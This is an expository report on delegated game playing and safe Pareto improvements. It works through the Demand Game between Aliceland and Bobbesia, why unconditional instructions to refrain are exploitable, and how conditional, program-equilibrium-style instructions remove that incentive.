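# Why instructions to delegated agents must depend on the opponent's instructions

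## The Demand Game and the choice of instructions

In delegated game playing, a term from game theory, the people with something at stake (the *original players*) leave the choice of moves to *representatives*, which can be humans or software. For example, a government might send negotiators to a border dispute, or the owner of a trading program might let it bid. The original player decides only what instruction to write. If the other side also delegates, this decision is difficult because an instruction can serve both sides well when both give it but still be a bad one to give alone.

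The central example in Oesterheld and Conitzer's *Safe Pareto improvements for delegated game playing* (2022) is the Demand Game, in which two countries dispute a desert and their parliaments delegate to commissions. Oesterheld and Conitzer were looking for instructions that leave everybody at least as well off as plain delegation would, without anybody having to predict how the representatives will play. The idea grew out of surrogate goals, which are meant to protect against threats. A designer gives an agent an extra goal to care about, so that opponents threaten that goal instead of the real one. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Oesterheld proposed surrogate goals in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann coined the name in a 2017 blog post.

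### Two countries and a desert

Aliceland and Bobbesia lie on either side of a thinly settled desert that neither country wanted until geologists found oil there. Each now has to settle two things at once, whether to claim the desert and whether to raise an army. That makes four actions:

- DM ("Demand with Military"): invade the desert and annex it.
- RM ("Refrain with Military"): leave the desert to the other country, but raise an army to guard the existing borders.
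- DL ("Demand with Leader"): claim the desert by sending only the country's leader, with no army.
- RL: make no claim and raise no army.

The *payoffs* are numbers that measure how good each outcome is for each country. Aliceland picks the row, Bobbesia picks the column, and each cell lists Aliceland's payoff first.

| | DM | RM | DL | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **DM** (army, claim) | −3, −3 | 2, 0 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
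| **RM** (army, no claim) | 0, 2 | 1, 1 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| **DL** (no army, claim) | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| **RL** (no army, no claim) | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

In the top left quarter, both countries have armies. If both invade, they fight a devastating war and get −3 each. If only one invades, it takes the oil and gets 2, while the other gets 0. In the bottom right quarter, neither country has an army. The one big difference is that if both claim the oil, there is no war and each gets 1. In the remaining two quarters, only one country is armed. It knows this and invades, getting 5 while its neighbour gets −5.

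One action *strictly dominates* another if it gives a higher payoff whatever the other side does. Across the columns of the table, Aliceland's payoffs are −3, 2, 5 and 5 from DM, 0, 1, 5 and 5 from RM, −5, −5, 1 and 2 from DL, and −5, −5, 0 and 1 from RL. Each armed action (DM or RM) therefore strictly dominates each unarmed one (DL or RL). The table is symmetric, so the same is true for Bobbesia, and a competent player on either side who plays the game only once will raise an army.

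That leaves the top left quarter, a version of the game of Chicken, in which each side would like to press ahead while the other gives way. A *best reply* is an action that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the other player does. The best reply to DM is RM, since 0 is better than −3, and the best reply to RM is DM, since 2 is better than 1. A *Nash equilibrium* is a pair of strategies that are best replies to each other. The game has two Nash equilibria in which neither player randomises. In one, Aliceland invades and Bobbesia stays at home, and in the other, Bobbesia invades and Aliceland stays at home.

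There is also a *mixed* equilibrium, in which both countries randomise. Suppose Bobbesia plays DM with probability p. Then DM is worth −3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 − 5p to Aliceland, and RM is worth 0 × p + 1 × (1 − p) = 1 − p. Aliceland is willing to randomise only if the two are equal, which happens at p = 1/4. So each country plays DM with probability 1/4 and RM with probability 3/4, as Oesterheld and Conitzer note, and each has an expected payoff of 1 − 1/4 = 0.75. War breaks out when both play DM, which happens with probability 1/16.

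Oesterheld and Conitzer call one outcome a *Pareto improvement* on another if no player is worse off in it, and a strict one if at least one player also gains. Peace between two armed countries gives each a payoff of 1, so it is a strict Pareto improvement on war, which gives each −3. It is not a Pareto improvement on the outcome in which Aliceland invades alone, because Aliceland's payoff would drop from 2 to 1. Peace is also not an equilibrium, because a country that expects the other to stay at home does better by invading.

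### Why the parliaments delegate

The game has three equilibria and no obvious way to choose among them, so each country's parliament appoints a commission to decide. Alice leads Aliceland's commission and Bob leads Bobbesia's. A parliament could order its commission to play DM, but it trusts the commission's judgment more than its own. Its natural choice is therefore the *default instruction*, which in effect says "play the original game as well as you can". The commission can still take any of the four actions, and it pursues the country's true payoffs. Aliceland might back this up with a contract that pays Alice in proportion to how well the country does.

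Economists who write about delegation mostly focus on the problem of agents with their own interests, and on contracts that make them act for their principals. Oesterheld and Conitzer instead assume that Alice shares Aliceland's goals and Bob shares Bobbesia's. War is still possible, because two brilliant strategists can each choose DM.

The parliaments do not know how likely that is. If they could work out how the commissions would play, they would have less reason to appoint them. Game theory does not give them the answer either, and Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025), in *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria*, call the choice between equilibria an "unsolved and probably unsolvable problem". They do not assume that two countries in identical positions will reach the symmetric equilibrium, worth 0.75, because they made the game symmetric only to keep it simple, and in many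 games it is unclear which equilibrium the players should choose. They treat the parliaments as facing Knightian uncertainty, which means that the parliaments cannot put probabilities on what may happen.

This rules out the most obvious remedy, a treaty to toss a coin for the desert. The winner would get 2 and the loser 0, an average of 1 each, so both parliaments would gain if they agreed that default play was worth 0.75. But if each thinks its own commission is the tougher one and expects a payoff close to 2, no treaty can give both what they expect without one, because no pair of payoffs in the table adds up to more than 2. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) describes a similar deadlock between two countries that dispute a newly ice-free seaway. Both expect a payoff of 5, but no joint plan gives both more than 3.5. The expectations need not be sincere. *Expanding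 and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) points out that a player in Chicken has reason to claim to expect the favourable equilibrium whatever they really believe, since the claim supports the demand that the other side give way.

### Instructions as moves

The parliaments therefore play a game of their own before the commissions meet. Each parliament's move is to choose an instruction. The commissions carry out these instructions, their actions lead to one of the sixteen outcomes in the table, and the countries receive the true payoffs. This game between the original players is the *meta-game*.

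The instructions are binding, like a contract, and public, so each commission can see the other's. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest two ways to achieve this. The original players might hire human representatives under contracts that fix their pay for each outcome, and one contract might refer to the other. Or the representatives might be software agents whose goals are written into smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that anyone can check.

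A parliament can tell its commission to take a particular action, or it can give the default instruction. It can also tell the commission to play a different game, made up of some of the original actions with payoffs the parliament chooses, and leave the commission to work out how to play that game well. Because instructions are public, an instruction can also depend on the other side's instruction, as in the literature on program equilibrium, where players submit computer programs that can read one another's code.

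The commissions choose their actions simultaneously and only once. They cannot make binding promises or delegate to subcommittees, so only the parliaments can make commitments. Without this restriction, the argument from dominance would fail. If Alice and Bob could sign an enforceable pact to leave both armies at home, DL and RL would be serious options again, even though DM and RM do better in every column.

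### An order to leave the army at home

Oesterheld and Conitzer's proposal is that both parliaments give what may be called the *refraining instruction*. (What the country gives up is the army. It remains free to claim the desert.) The instruction has two parts. The commission must choose between DL and RL, and it must treat the double claim, DL against DL, as if it were worth −3, the payoff of war. If both commissions have these orders, they face the following game:

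| | DL | RL |
|---|---|---|
| **DL** | −3, −3 | 2, 0 |
| **RL** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

Alice and Bob pursue these payoffs, and their parliaments may pay them accordingly. The payoffs differ from the countries' true payoffs only in the cell where both leaders turn up in the desert. In that case, Alice and Bob do as badly as if they had started a war, while Aliceland and Bobbesia get 1 each.

The false −3 is needed because a parliament that expects to win the desert would refuse an instruction that only forbade the armies. With the true payoffs, DL gives 1 against DL and 2 against RL, while RL gives 0 and 1. DL strictly dominates RL, so both commissions would claim the desert and each country would get 1. That is better than war and better than the 0.75 of the mixed equilibrium, but a country whose commission would have won the desert under the default instruction would get 1 instead of 2. The false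 payoff restores the risk that made the commissions cautious, and with it each side's chance of winning the desert.

The new game has the same payoffs as the top left quarter of the original table, with DL in place of DM and RL in place of RM. This makes the two games *isomorphic*, meaning that their actions match up one to one and each player's payoffs in one game are a positive multiple of their payoffs in the other, plus a constant. Here the multiple is 1 and the constant is 0. Renaming actions and rescaling payoffs in this way does not change which actions are best replies or which pairs are equilibria.

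Oesterheld and Conitzer make two assumptions about representatives to predict what Alice and Bob will do from the similarity of the two games. The first is that representatives never play a strictly dominated action, and that eliminating such an action does not change how they play the rest of the game. Alice and Bob would therefore play the full Demand Game exactly as they would play its top left quarter. The second is that representatives play isomorphic games in matching ways once no dominated actions remain. If Alice and Bob would have chosen DM and RM under the default instruction, they will therefore choose DL and RL under the refraining one.

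Together, the assumptions link each possible result of default play to one result of refraining play. The last column gives the probability of each row if the commissions play the mixed equilibrium.

| Default play | Refraining play | True payoffs, default | True payoffs, refraining | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DM, DM | DL, DL | −3, −3 | 1, 1 | 1/16 |
| DM, RM | DL, RL | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 3/16 |
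| RM, DM | RL, DL | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 3/16 |
| RM, RM | RL, RL | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 9/16 |

Three of the four rows leave both countries with what they would have had anyway. In the remaining row, a meeting of the two leaders replaces a war, and each country gets 1 instead of −3. Under the mixed equilibrium, this raises each country's expected payoff from 0.75 to 1, because there was a one in sixteen chance of war and avoiding it saves each country 4 points. More generally, if the commissions would have gone to war with probability q, each country gains 4q on average. A parliament can tell that this gain is never negative without knowing q.

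This is what Oesterheld and Conitzer mean by a *safe Pareto improvement* (SPI). Let G be the original game, G′ the game that the new instructions describe, Π(G) and Π(G′) the outcomes that the representatives reach in each, and u the true payoffs of the original players. Then G′ is an SPI on G if u(Π(G′)) ≥ u(Π(G)) for every original player with certainty. Both sides of the inequality use the true payoffs, and the false −3 affects the comparison only by changing what the representatives do. "With certainty" means that the inequality holds however the representatives play, as long as they satisfy the assumptions. The improvement is strict if war had any chance of occurring under the default.

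Later papers define SPIs differently. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) counts any change to the players' strategies as an SPI if it leaves everyone at least as well off whatever the original strategies were, with or without altered payoffs. Sauerberg and Oesterheld's *Expanding and Evaluating* instead builds the two assumptions into the definition. Once the dominated actions are removed from both games, the remaining games must be isomorphic, and every matched outcome must be at least as good for everyone, with some outcome better for someone. The Demand Game also passes this test.

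### How much the assumptions carry

The elimination assumption is the easier one to accept. Game theorists have rarely disputed removing strictly dominated actions, and no Nash equilibrium includes an action removed this way. The assumption does depend on the ban on further commitments and on the commissions playing only once.

The isomorphism assumption can also fail because people do not choose on payoffs alone. Thomas Schelling, the economist who introduced the idea of focal points, pointed out that labels and context can lead players to one equilibrium among several, and sending an army into a desert is very different from sending a head of state. Suppose Bob is timid with soldiers and bold with diplomats, although his payoffs are the same in both games. Then he may play RM under the default instruction and DL under the refraining one. If Alice would have stayed at home in both cases,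 Aliceland's payoff falls from 1 to 0, so the refraining instruction is not a safe improvement.

Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that any context which influences play should count as part of the description of the game. Two games with different contexts would then no longer be the same game under different names, and the assumption would apply to them only if the instructions also carried over the context. This keeps the assumption consistent but means it covers fewer cases. The assumption seems a fair description of a program that responds only to the payoffs in its instructions, but it is much less certain for two human commissions who know that no army is coming.

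Representatives who satisfy both assumptions are at least possible, and Oesterheld and Conitzer describe some. Suppose Alice and Bob each own a book with a page for every game that has no dominated actions, except that isomorphic games share a page. Each page recommends an action. Faced with any game, Alice strikes out the dominated actions, finds the page for the game that remains, and translates its recommendation into that game's actions. Alice and Bob would each use the same page for the top left quarter of the Demand Game as for the game without armies. Their books may still disagree about who should give way, so a clash is as likely under the refraining instruction as under the default, but under the refraining instruction it does the countries no harm.

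Each parliament has reason to prefer that both give the refraining instruction rather than that both give the default one, whatever it believes about Alice and Bob. But each parliament controls only its own instruction. An SPI leaves everyone better off if everyone adopts it, but, as the Center on Long-Term Risk points out in its 2026 research agenda, it does not follow that each party wants to adopt it. Aliceland's parliament can order Alice to leave the army at home, but it cannot give Bob the same order. Bobbesia may still leave all four actions open to Bob and have him play for the true payoffs. Each parliament therefore has to decide whether to give the refraining instruction when the other might not.

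## How an unconditional instruction to refrain is exploited

Suppose Aliceland's parliament gives Alice the refraining instruction and attaches no condition. Alice must choose between DL and RL whatever orders Bob receives. Because the instruction is public and binding, Bobbesia's parliament knows that Aliceland will have no army and cannot change its mind later. It can work out what each of its own possible instructions would bring:

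| Bobbesia's instruction | What Bob does | Bobbesia's payoff | Aliceland's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always DM | Invades | 5 | −5 |
| Always RM | Raises an army | 5 | −5 |
| Default | Chooses DM or RM | 5 | −5 |
| Refraining | Chooses DL or RL | 0, 1 or 2 | 0, 1 or 2 |

In Oesterheld and Conitzer's story, an armed country invades when it notices that its neighbour is unarmed, so RM has the same payoff as DM against an unarmed neighbour, even though "always RM" looks like a defensive order. Under the default instruction, Bob will raise an army anyway, which gives Bobbesia a payoff at least 3 higher than not raising one.

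Immediately after proposing the refraining instruction, Oesterheld and Conitzer write that "one of the countries could profit from deviating" unless each country's instruction depends on the other's. They return to this problem when they describe the meta-game, asking whether the opponent of a player who gives the refraining instruction could instruct her own representative to play DM.

Alice's skill does not help Aliceland here, because DL and RL both lead to −5. That is worse than the worst result under the default instruction, a war worth −3. A country's *threat point* is the lowest payoff the other side can force on it when the country responds as well as possible. In the Demand Game each country's threat point is 0, because a country that raises an army and stays at home never gets less than that. The unconditional order lowers Aliceland's threat point to −5.

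Bobbesia also gets 5 without planning any of this, for example if its parliament has never heard of safe Pareto improvements and leaves Bob with the default instruction.

Bobbesia might still hold back out of decency or fear for its reputation. But the payoffs are supposed to measure everything a country cares about, so the 5 should already reflect these concerns. If it doesn't, let c be the amount by which they lower Bobbesia's payoff from attacking an unarmed neighbour, so that keeping an army earns 5 − c. Refraining earns 1 on average if the commissions play the mixed equilibrium, so c would have to be at least 4 for Bobbesia to hold back, which is as much as a country loses when war replaces peace. Sauerberg and Oesterheld list reputation, along with courts, among the things that can make a promise credible, but they mean the penalty for breaking a promise, and Bobbesia has not made a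 promise.

### A Prisoner's Dilemma between instructions

Bobbesia's parliament would make the same choice if it had to decide at the same time as Aliceland, without knowing what Aliceland had ordered. The table below shows the meta-game when each parliament can choose only between the unconditional instruction to refrain and the default. It was calculated for this report from Oesterheld and Conitzer's payoffs, and it assumes that the commissions play the mixed equilibrium whenever they have the same instruction. Aliceland picks the row, and its payoff is listed first.

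| | Refrain unconditionally | Default |
|---|---|---|
| **Refrain unconditionally** | 1, 1 | −5, 5 |
| **Default** | 5, −5 | 0.75, 0.75 |

If Bobbesia refrains, Aliceland gets 5 from the default instruction and 1 from refraining. If Bobbesia gives the default instruction, Aliceland gets 0.75 from the default and −5 from refraining. The default is better in both cases, so it strictly dominates refraining. The same holds for Bobbesia. Both parliaments therefore give the default instruction and get 0.75 each, although they would get 1 each if both refrained.

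This is a *Prisoner's Dilemma*, a game in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In Oesterheld and Conitzer's version, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 1. In the meta-game, "refrain unconditionally" corresponds to cooperating and "default" to defecting.

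The commissions play Chicken, which has several equilibria, but the parliaments' choice between these two instructions has a single, bad equilibrium.

The dilemma does not depend on the mixed equilibrium. However the commissions play, a country gets at most 2 by refraining when the other refrains, but could get 5 by keeping its army. If the other country gives the default instruction, a country gets at least −3 by doing the same, but −5 by refraining. The default therefore strictly dominates the refraining instruction for any beliefs about Alice and Bob. If there would otherwise be any chance of war, joint refraining is also better for both countries, which makes the meta-game a Prisoner's Dilemma.

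A parliament that cannot put probabilities on its commission's choices can therefore be sure that it is at least as well off if both countries refrain as if neither does, and that it is always worse off if it refrains without making sure the other country does too.

### Better for everyone, but not for anyone alone

These two claims differ because the definition of an SPI compares only the top left cell of the meta-game with the bottom right one. It does not cover the cells in which only one country has changed its instruction, which are the ones a parliament has to worry about. The claims are easy to confuse because an SPI sounds like something every player would want to adopt.

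Sauerberg and Oesterheld study *disarmament*, by which they mean a commitment not to take certain actions, whether or not the actions involve weapons. When one player disarms alone, they consider it natural to look for a "safe u₁ improvement", a disarmament that is sure to be better for the player who makes it (Player 1, whose payoff is u₁). Aliceland fails this standard if it gives up its army alone, because it gets −5 when it would have got at least −3 by default. Only Bobbesia is sure to gain, since it gets 5 instead of at most 2.

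So the same action by Aliceland can be half of an SPI or a gift to Bobbesia, depending on what Bobbesia does. Sauerberg and Oesterheld also describe disarmament in which each player gives up actions only if the other makes the corresponding commitment. The instruction to refrain needs this kind of condition.

### When an unconditional instruction invites deviation

An unconditional instruction gives the other side a reason to deviate exactly when the other side has a better reply than the one hoped for. Suppose Aliceland orders x and hopes that Bobbesia will answer with y. Bobbesia gains by deviating if and only if there is some other answer y′ for which u_B(x, y′) > u_B(x, y), where u_B is Bobbesia's true payoff.

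This follows directly from the meaning of "best reply", but it tells a parliament what to check. It is not enough that both countries would gain if Bobbesia gave the hoped-for answer. Aliceland has to ask whether Bobbesia could do better still with another answer, given that Aliceland's order will stay the same. The Demand Game has examples of both kinds:

| Aliceland's unconditional instruction | Hoped-for answer | Bobbesia's best reply | Payoffs if Bobbesia gives its best reply |
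|---|---|---|---|
| Always DM | RM | RM | 2, 0 |
| Always RM | RM | DM | 0, 2 |
| Refraining | Refraining | Any instruction that leads Bob to raise an army | −5, 5 |

"Always DM" passes the test. If Alice is certain to invade, Bobbesia's best reply is to stay at home with an army, which is what Aliceland wanted. But if both parliaments give this order at the same time, the result is war. Passing the test means only that Bobbesia cannot take advantage of the order, which may still be unwise.

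"Always RM" fails. Aliceland hopes for peace between two armed countries, worth 1 to each, but Bobbesia can get 2 by taking the desert. Aliceland then gets 0, which is no worse than its threat point, because it kept its army. The refraining instruction leaves Aliceland even worse off, because Aliceland gives up the army that would have limited its losses. An unconditional instruction can be enough in games where the other side's best reply is the play that the restrained player hopes for.

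### Committing to sets of actions

The refraining instruction rules out two of Alice's actions and lets her choose between the other two. Economists have studied such commitments without the altered payoffs. In *Bilateral Commitment*, Bade, Haeringer and Renou (2006) start from Schelling's observation that a player can gain an advantage by committing to an action, and ask what happens if both players can commit. If each can commit only to a single action, neither gains an advantage in equilibrium, and the result is a Nash equilibrium of the original game. They therefore let players commit to sets of actions. Their examples include a general who burns a bridge behind his troops and a candidate who promises not to raise taxes by more than a certain percentage.

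Their model has two players and two stages. Each player chooses an action on a scale from 0 to 1, such as a tax rate. In the first stage, both players simultaneously commit to staying within an interval on the scale. In the second, they see each other's intervals and choose their actions. The intervals are unconditional because neither player can make their own depend on the other's. Bade and colleagues assume that a player's payoff changes continuously and has a single peak as the player moves along the scale. They call a pair of actions *implementable* if it can result from a *subgame-perfect equilibrium*, in which neither player could gain by acting differently at either stage.

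Bade and colleagues prove that in any implementable pair, at least one player's action is a best reply in the original game. If both players were at the edge of their intervals and wanted to go further, one of them could have chosen a slightly different interval that let it move closer to its best reply. The other would not react, because it would still want to go further and so would stay at its own edge. The first player would gain, so the original pair of intervals was not an equilibrium. Mutual restraint, where both players hold back from what they would rather do, is therefore impossible in this model.

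One application is a tax treaty between two countries that tax capital, which can move freely between them. Each is tempted to undercut the other, and in equilibrium both set their rates too low to pay for the public services they want. If one country commits to a higher rate, the other's best reply is to raise its own rate to somewhat below the first's, and both gain. The second country can commit not to exceed a certain rate, which removes the first country's reason to lead even higher. Such commitments can implement a range of outcomes that includes the old equilibrium, and every other outcome in the range is better for both countries.

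None of them is efficient, however, because both countries could do better. The country that follows is at its best reply, where its payoff curve is flat. If it raised its rate slightly, it would lose almost nothing, while the leader would gain noticeably. The leader could then raise its own rate by a much smaller amount and more than make up the follower's loss. Both would be better off, but the follower would no longer be at its best reply and would want to cut its rate again. Bade and colleagues prove more generally that when payoffs are smooth, implementable outcomes away from the ends of the scale are generically inefficient, meaning that any exceptions disappear under small changes to the payoffs.

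Commitments to sets can still be worth making. In *Bilateral commitment* (2009), the published version of the paper, Bade, Haeringer and Renou stress that in some games these commitments lead to outcomes that are better for both players than every Nash equilibrium of the original game.

The Demand Game has only four actions, so these theorems do not apply to it directly. Renou (2009), in *Commitment games*, works out which payoffs players can reach when they commit to some of their strategies in a first stage and play the remaining game in a second. Ishii (2022), in *Commitment games revisited*, illustrates this two-stage model with a small game:

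| | a | b |
|---|---|---|
| **a** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **b** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

For the row player, b strictly dominates a. The column player expects b and answers with b, so both get 1. If the row player gives up b unconditionally, the column player has no reason to take advantage, because its best reply is a, which gives both players 2.

No pair of unconditional commitments to sets of actions, however, can disarm both countries in equilibrium. To end up unarmed, each country must rule out both DM and RM in the first stage, because a commission that still had either action would use it against an unarmed neighbour. But if Aliceland rules out both, Bobbesia gets 5 by keeping one of them and at most 2 by giving up both.

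Renou finds that commitment can lead to efficient outcomes when players repeat a Prisoner's Dilemma a fixed number of times. This does not conflict with the argument about armies, because a strategy in a repeated game is a plan for all the rounds and can make later moves depend on what the other player did earlier. A player who commits to a set of such plans can commit to a form of retaliation, which is not possible when the commissions play only once.

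### Disarming in steps

If giving up an army all at once is too dangerous, the countries might try to do it gradually. In the model of Bade and colleagues, this makes no difference, because players can reach in a single round of commitment any outcome they can reach in several. But Ishii shows that the number of rounds can matter when players have a finite list of actions. In one of his games, the only Nash equilibrium gives each player a payoff of 1, and with one round of non-random commitments they can reach at most 2 each. With four rounds they can reach 9 and 10. They take turns giving up actions, and each removal makes it safe for the other player to give up something in the next round.

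Deng and Conitzer (2017), in *Disarmament Games*, study sequences of this kind. In the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who gives up Defect gets nothing in return, since the other player simply goes on defecting. Their opening example is a modified Prisoner's Dilemma with a third action, Painful, which leaves both players with little or nothing:

| | Defect | Cooperate | Painful |
|---|---|---|---|
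| **Defect** | 1, 1 | 4, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| **Cooperate** | 0, 4 | 3, 3 | 0.1, 0 |
| **Painful** | 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0.1 | 0, 0 |

Defect strictly dominates both other actions, so each player gets 1 if nobody disarms. Suppose the row player gives up Defect first. If the column player still defects, the row player's best reply is Painful, and both get 0.5. If the column player also gives up Defect, Cooperate becomes the dominant action for both, and both get 3. The column player therefore gives up Defect too. The row player can safely go first because it can still play Painful, which makes defecting unattractive to the column player.

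Deng and Conitzer derive a general condition from this. A sequence of removals can be part of an equilibrium only if, whenever it is a player's turn, that player's threat point in the current game (which they call the *security level*) is no higher than the player's final payoff. The Demand Game cannot meet this condition, even if disarmament is divided into steps. Whatever the order of removals, one country must be the first to give up its last armed action. The other country then still has DM or RM and can guarantee itself 5, but can get at most 2 by continuing to disarm.

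In the game with Painful, the row player could still punish the other player after giving up Defect. Aliceland has no such action, because DL and RL do not harm a country with an army.

Deng and Conitzer find a way round this if players can reduce the *probability* of an action instead of giving it up entirely. In the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, each player might accept a cap on how often they may defect, and the two might take turns lowering their caps. If the players knew which step was last, whoever had to take it would have no reason to, and the earlier steps would then fail for the same reason. So after each step, a random draw decides whether the reductions stop. The caps must also come down gradually. If the chance of stopping is very small, a player can cut their cap to about a third of its previous level in one step, but a larger cut would tempt the other player to stop and take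 advantage.

They prove that with enough small steps, players can get as close as they like to an equilibrium that gives each at least a chosen payoff, provided that the chosen payoffs are possible in the game and above both threat points. In the Demand Game the threat points are 0, so a payoff of 1 for each country is possible in principle. The parliaments would first have to agree to aim for it, which is difficult if each expects its own commission to win the desert. The method also differs from an unconditional order to refrain, because each country lowers its cap only as long as the other has kept to the plan. If one stops, the other stops too and uses its remaining force to hold the first to its threat point.

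## How a conditional instruction removes the incentive

A parliament can also use a single conditional instruction to make its restraint depend on the other country's. Alice leaves the army at home if Bob has matching orders, and otherwise carries out a *fallback*. If Aliceland chooses its fallback well, Bobbesia gains nothing by arming, because it would no longer face an unarmed neighbour. Researchers first worked this out for the Prisoner's Dilemma, where the arithmetic is shorter.

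### Cooperating only with a copy

Suppose both players in Oesterheld and Conitzer's Prisoner's Dilemma tell their representatives to cooperate if the opponent's instruction is identical to their own, and otherwise to defect. The two instructions match, so both representatives cooperate and each player gets 3.

If one player switches to any other instruction, the two instructions no longer match, so the opponent's representative defects. The player who switched then gets 2 by defecting or 1 by cooperating, both less than the 3 from mutual cooperation. Getting 4 would require the opponent's representative to cooperate, which it does only when the instructions match.

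R. Preston McAfee wrote down such an instruction in a 1984 manuscript on computability in economic decisions. Howard (1988), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, suggested replacing the players with computer programs that receive the opponent's program as data. According to *Program equilibrium* (van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge, 2013), Howard showed that a program can recognise itself. He wrote one in BASIC that prints "Same Program" when it receives an exact copy of itself and "Different Program" otherwise. Ariel Rubinstein took up the idea in his 1998 book *Modeling Bounded Rationality*. Later work, such as *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, calls the program CliqueBot.

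Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, turned the trick into a general theory. He starts from John von Neumann's observation that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read. In his example, two programmers each decide whether to open their private disk space to public use. Both are better off if both open their space, but each would rather keep their own private and use the other's. They submit programs to a computer, which runs both programs and lets each read the other's text. A *program equilibrium* is a Nash equilibrium of this game, in which the players choose programs. Tennenholtz proves that the Prisoner's Dilemma has a program equilibrium in which both players cooperate, even though they play only once.

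The program compares instructions, not actions, which matters because conditions on actions can contradict each other. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) describes two shops that each advertise a price of $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50. No pair of prices fits both promises, since each price would have to be $50 below the other. Likewise, if one player in the Prisoner's Dilemma commits to match the other's action and the other commits to do the opposite, no outcome satisfies both commitments. The game theorist Nigel Howard tried to avoid such contradictions in 1971 with an infinite hierarchy of rules, each level reacting to the level below. In Kalai and colleagues' simpler solution, an advertisement must name one price for each advertisement the competitor might place. Both texts exist before anyone sells anything, so the prices are always well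 defined.

### The instruction for the Demand Game

Oesterheld and Conitzer propose that each country's commission play the refraining game if the other country's instruction is analogous to its own, and otherwise play DM.

When the condition holds, this instruction still leaves Alice and Bob a game to play, whereas the Prisoner's Dilemma instruction has the representatives take a fixed action. Oesterheld and Conitzer allow the parliaments' programs to contain a command that amounts to "let the representative play this game".

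The fallback is DM because no other action limits Bobbesia as much. The table shows what Bobbesia can get against each of Aliceland's actions:

| Aliceland plays | Bobbesia gets from DM, RM, DL, RL | Bobbesia's best payoff |
|---|---|---|
| DM | −3, 0, −5, −5 | 0 |
| RM | 2, 1, −5, −5 | 2 |
| DL | 5, 5, 1, 0 | 5 |
| RL | 5, 5, 2, 1 | 5 |

Aliceland cannot do better by randomising, because RM always secures Bobbesia its threat point of 0, and more than that unless Aliceland is certain to play DM. In symbols,

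v_B = min over σ_A of max over σ_B of u_B(σ_A, σ_B) = 0,

where σ_A and σ_B are the two countries' strategies, randomised or not.

Suppose Aliceland has given the conditional instruction. If Bobbesia gives it too, the commissions play the refraining game and Bobbesia gets 0, 1 or 2 in true payoffs. If Bobbesia gives any other instruction, Alice invades and Bobbesia gets at most 0. Bobbesia therefore never does better by deviating, whatever its parliament believes about Alice and Bob. By contrast, deviating earned Bobbesia 5 when Aliceland's order to refrain was unconditional.

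How much Bobbesia loses by deviating depends on what its parliament expects. If it expects the commissions to play the mixed equilibrium, complying is worth 1 on average, and even the best deviation leaves Bobbesia 1 worse off. If it is certain that Bob will always give way to Alice, complying and ordering Bob to raise an army and stay at home are both worth 0, so Bobbesia has no reason either to deviate or to comply.

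Bobbesia's payoff from deviating to the default instruction also depends on how Bob reacts. A *responsive* representative reads the opponent's instruction and adapts to it. If Bob is responsive, he sees that Alice will invade, keeps his army at home and gets 0 for Bobbesia. If he plays as though both sides had default instructions, he still invades a quarter of the time, and Bobbesia gets −3 × 1/4 + 0 × 3/4 = −0.75 on average.

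If Bobbesia deviates but its army stays at home, punishing it gives Aliceland the desert and a payoff of 2, more than the 1 it would expect from joint restraint. The punishment hurts Aliceland only if Bobbesia also invades, because both countries then get −3. Alice has to invade even then, since the instructions are binding.

### Why the argument works for every SPI

Oesterheld and Conitzer's Theorem 1 extends this result from the Demand Game to games in general. For any SPI, there is a program equilibrium in which the representatives play it, as long as default play gives each original player at least their threat point.

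In the proof, every player submits the same program, which compares its own text with the text of every other player's program. If a player's text is different, the program helps hold that player to their threat point. If all the texts are the same, it tells the representative to play the improved game. The players can submit identical texts because each program receives its player's number as an input. Comparing texts also means the programs don't have to run one another, which could go on forever.

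Proposition 18, which contains the main step of the proof, shows that no player gains by submitting something else. Let G be the original game, G′ the improved game, v_i player i's threat point and E the expected value. Then

E[u_i(deviate)] ≤ v_i ≤ E[u_i(Π(G))] ≤ E[u_i(Π(G′))] = E[u_i(comply)].

From left to right:

- A deviator gets at most v_i because the other programs notice the changed text and hold the deviator to the threat point.
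- Default play gives at least v_i. This is the theorem's assumption.
- The improved game is at least as good as default play for every player. This is the definition of an SPI.
- If everyone complies, all the texts match and the representatives play the improved game.

In the Demand Game under the mixed equilibrium, the chain reads 0 ≤ 0 ≤ 0.75 ≤ 1.

The assumption about default play can fail, even though a representative can always secure the threat point by playing safe (RM in the Demand Game). If both representatives aim higher, they can end up below it. Suppose each commission invades with probability p, independently of the other. A country's expected payoff is then −3p² + 2p(1 − p) + (1 − p)² = 1 − 4p². This is negative if p is more than 1/2, so two commissions that invade this often would violate the assumption.

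The conditional instruction still works in that case because the refraining game never gives a country less than 0, so the proof can compare the threat point directly with the payoff of complying. In other games, the instruction can fail without the assumption. If default play gives a player much less than its threat point and the SPI raises that payoff only a little, the player would do better to deviate and accept the punishment.

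Oesterheld and Conitzer also mention a more familiar arrangement, in which the players all sign one contract that takes effect only when everyone has signed. Kalai and colleagues point out that an ordinary legal contract is also a conditional commitment, since each party's promise to honour it depends on the other's. A joint contract removes the need to compare separate texts, but it doesn't specify what a country does if the other refuses to sign.

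### Folk theorems

These results resemble older ones about repeated games. A *folk theorem* describes the equilibrium payoffs of a repeated game. Players can usually reach nearly any payoffs above their threat points, because they can use later rounds to punish a player who deviates. Van der Hoek and colleagues note that such punishment seems impossible in a game played only once. Programs that read one another make it possible, because a program can detect a deviation in the opponent's text before choosing an action.

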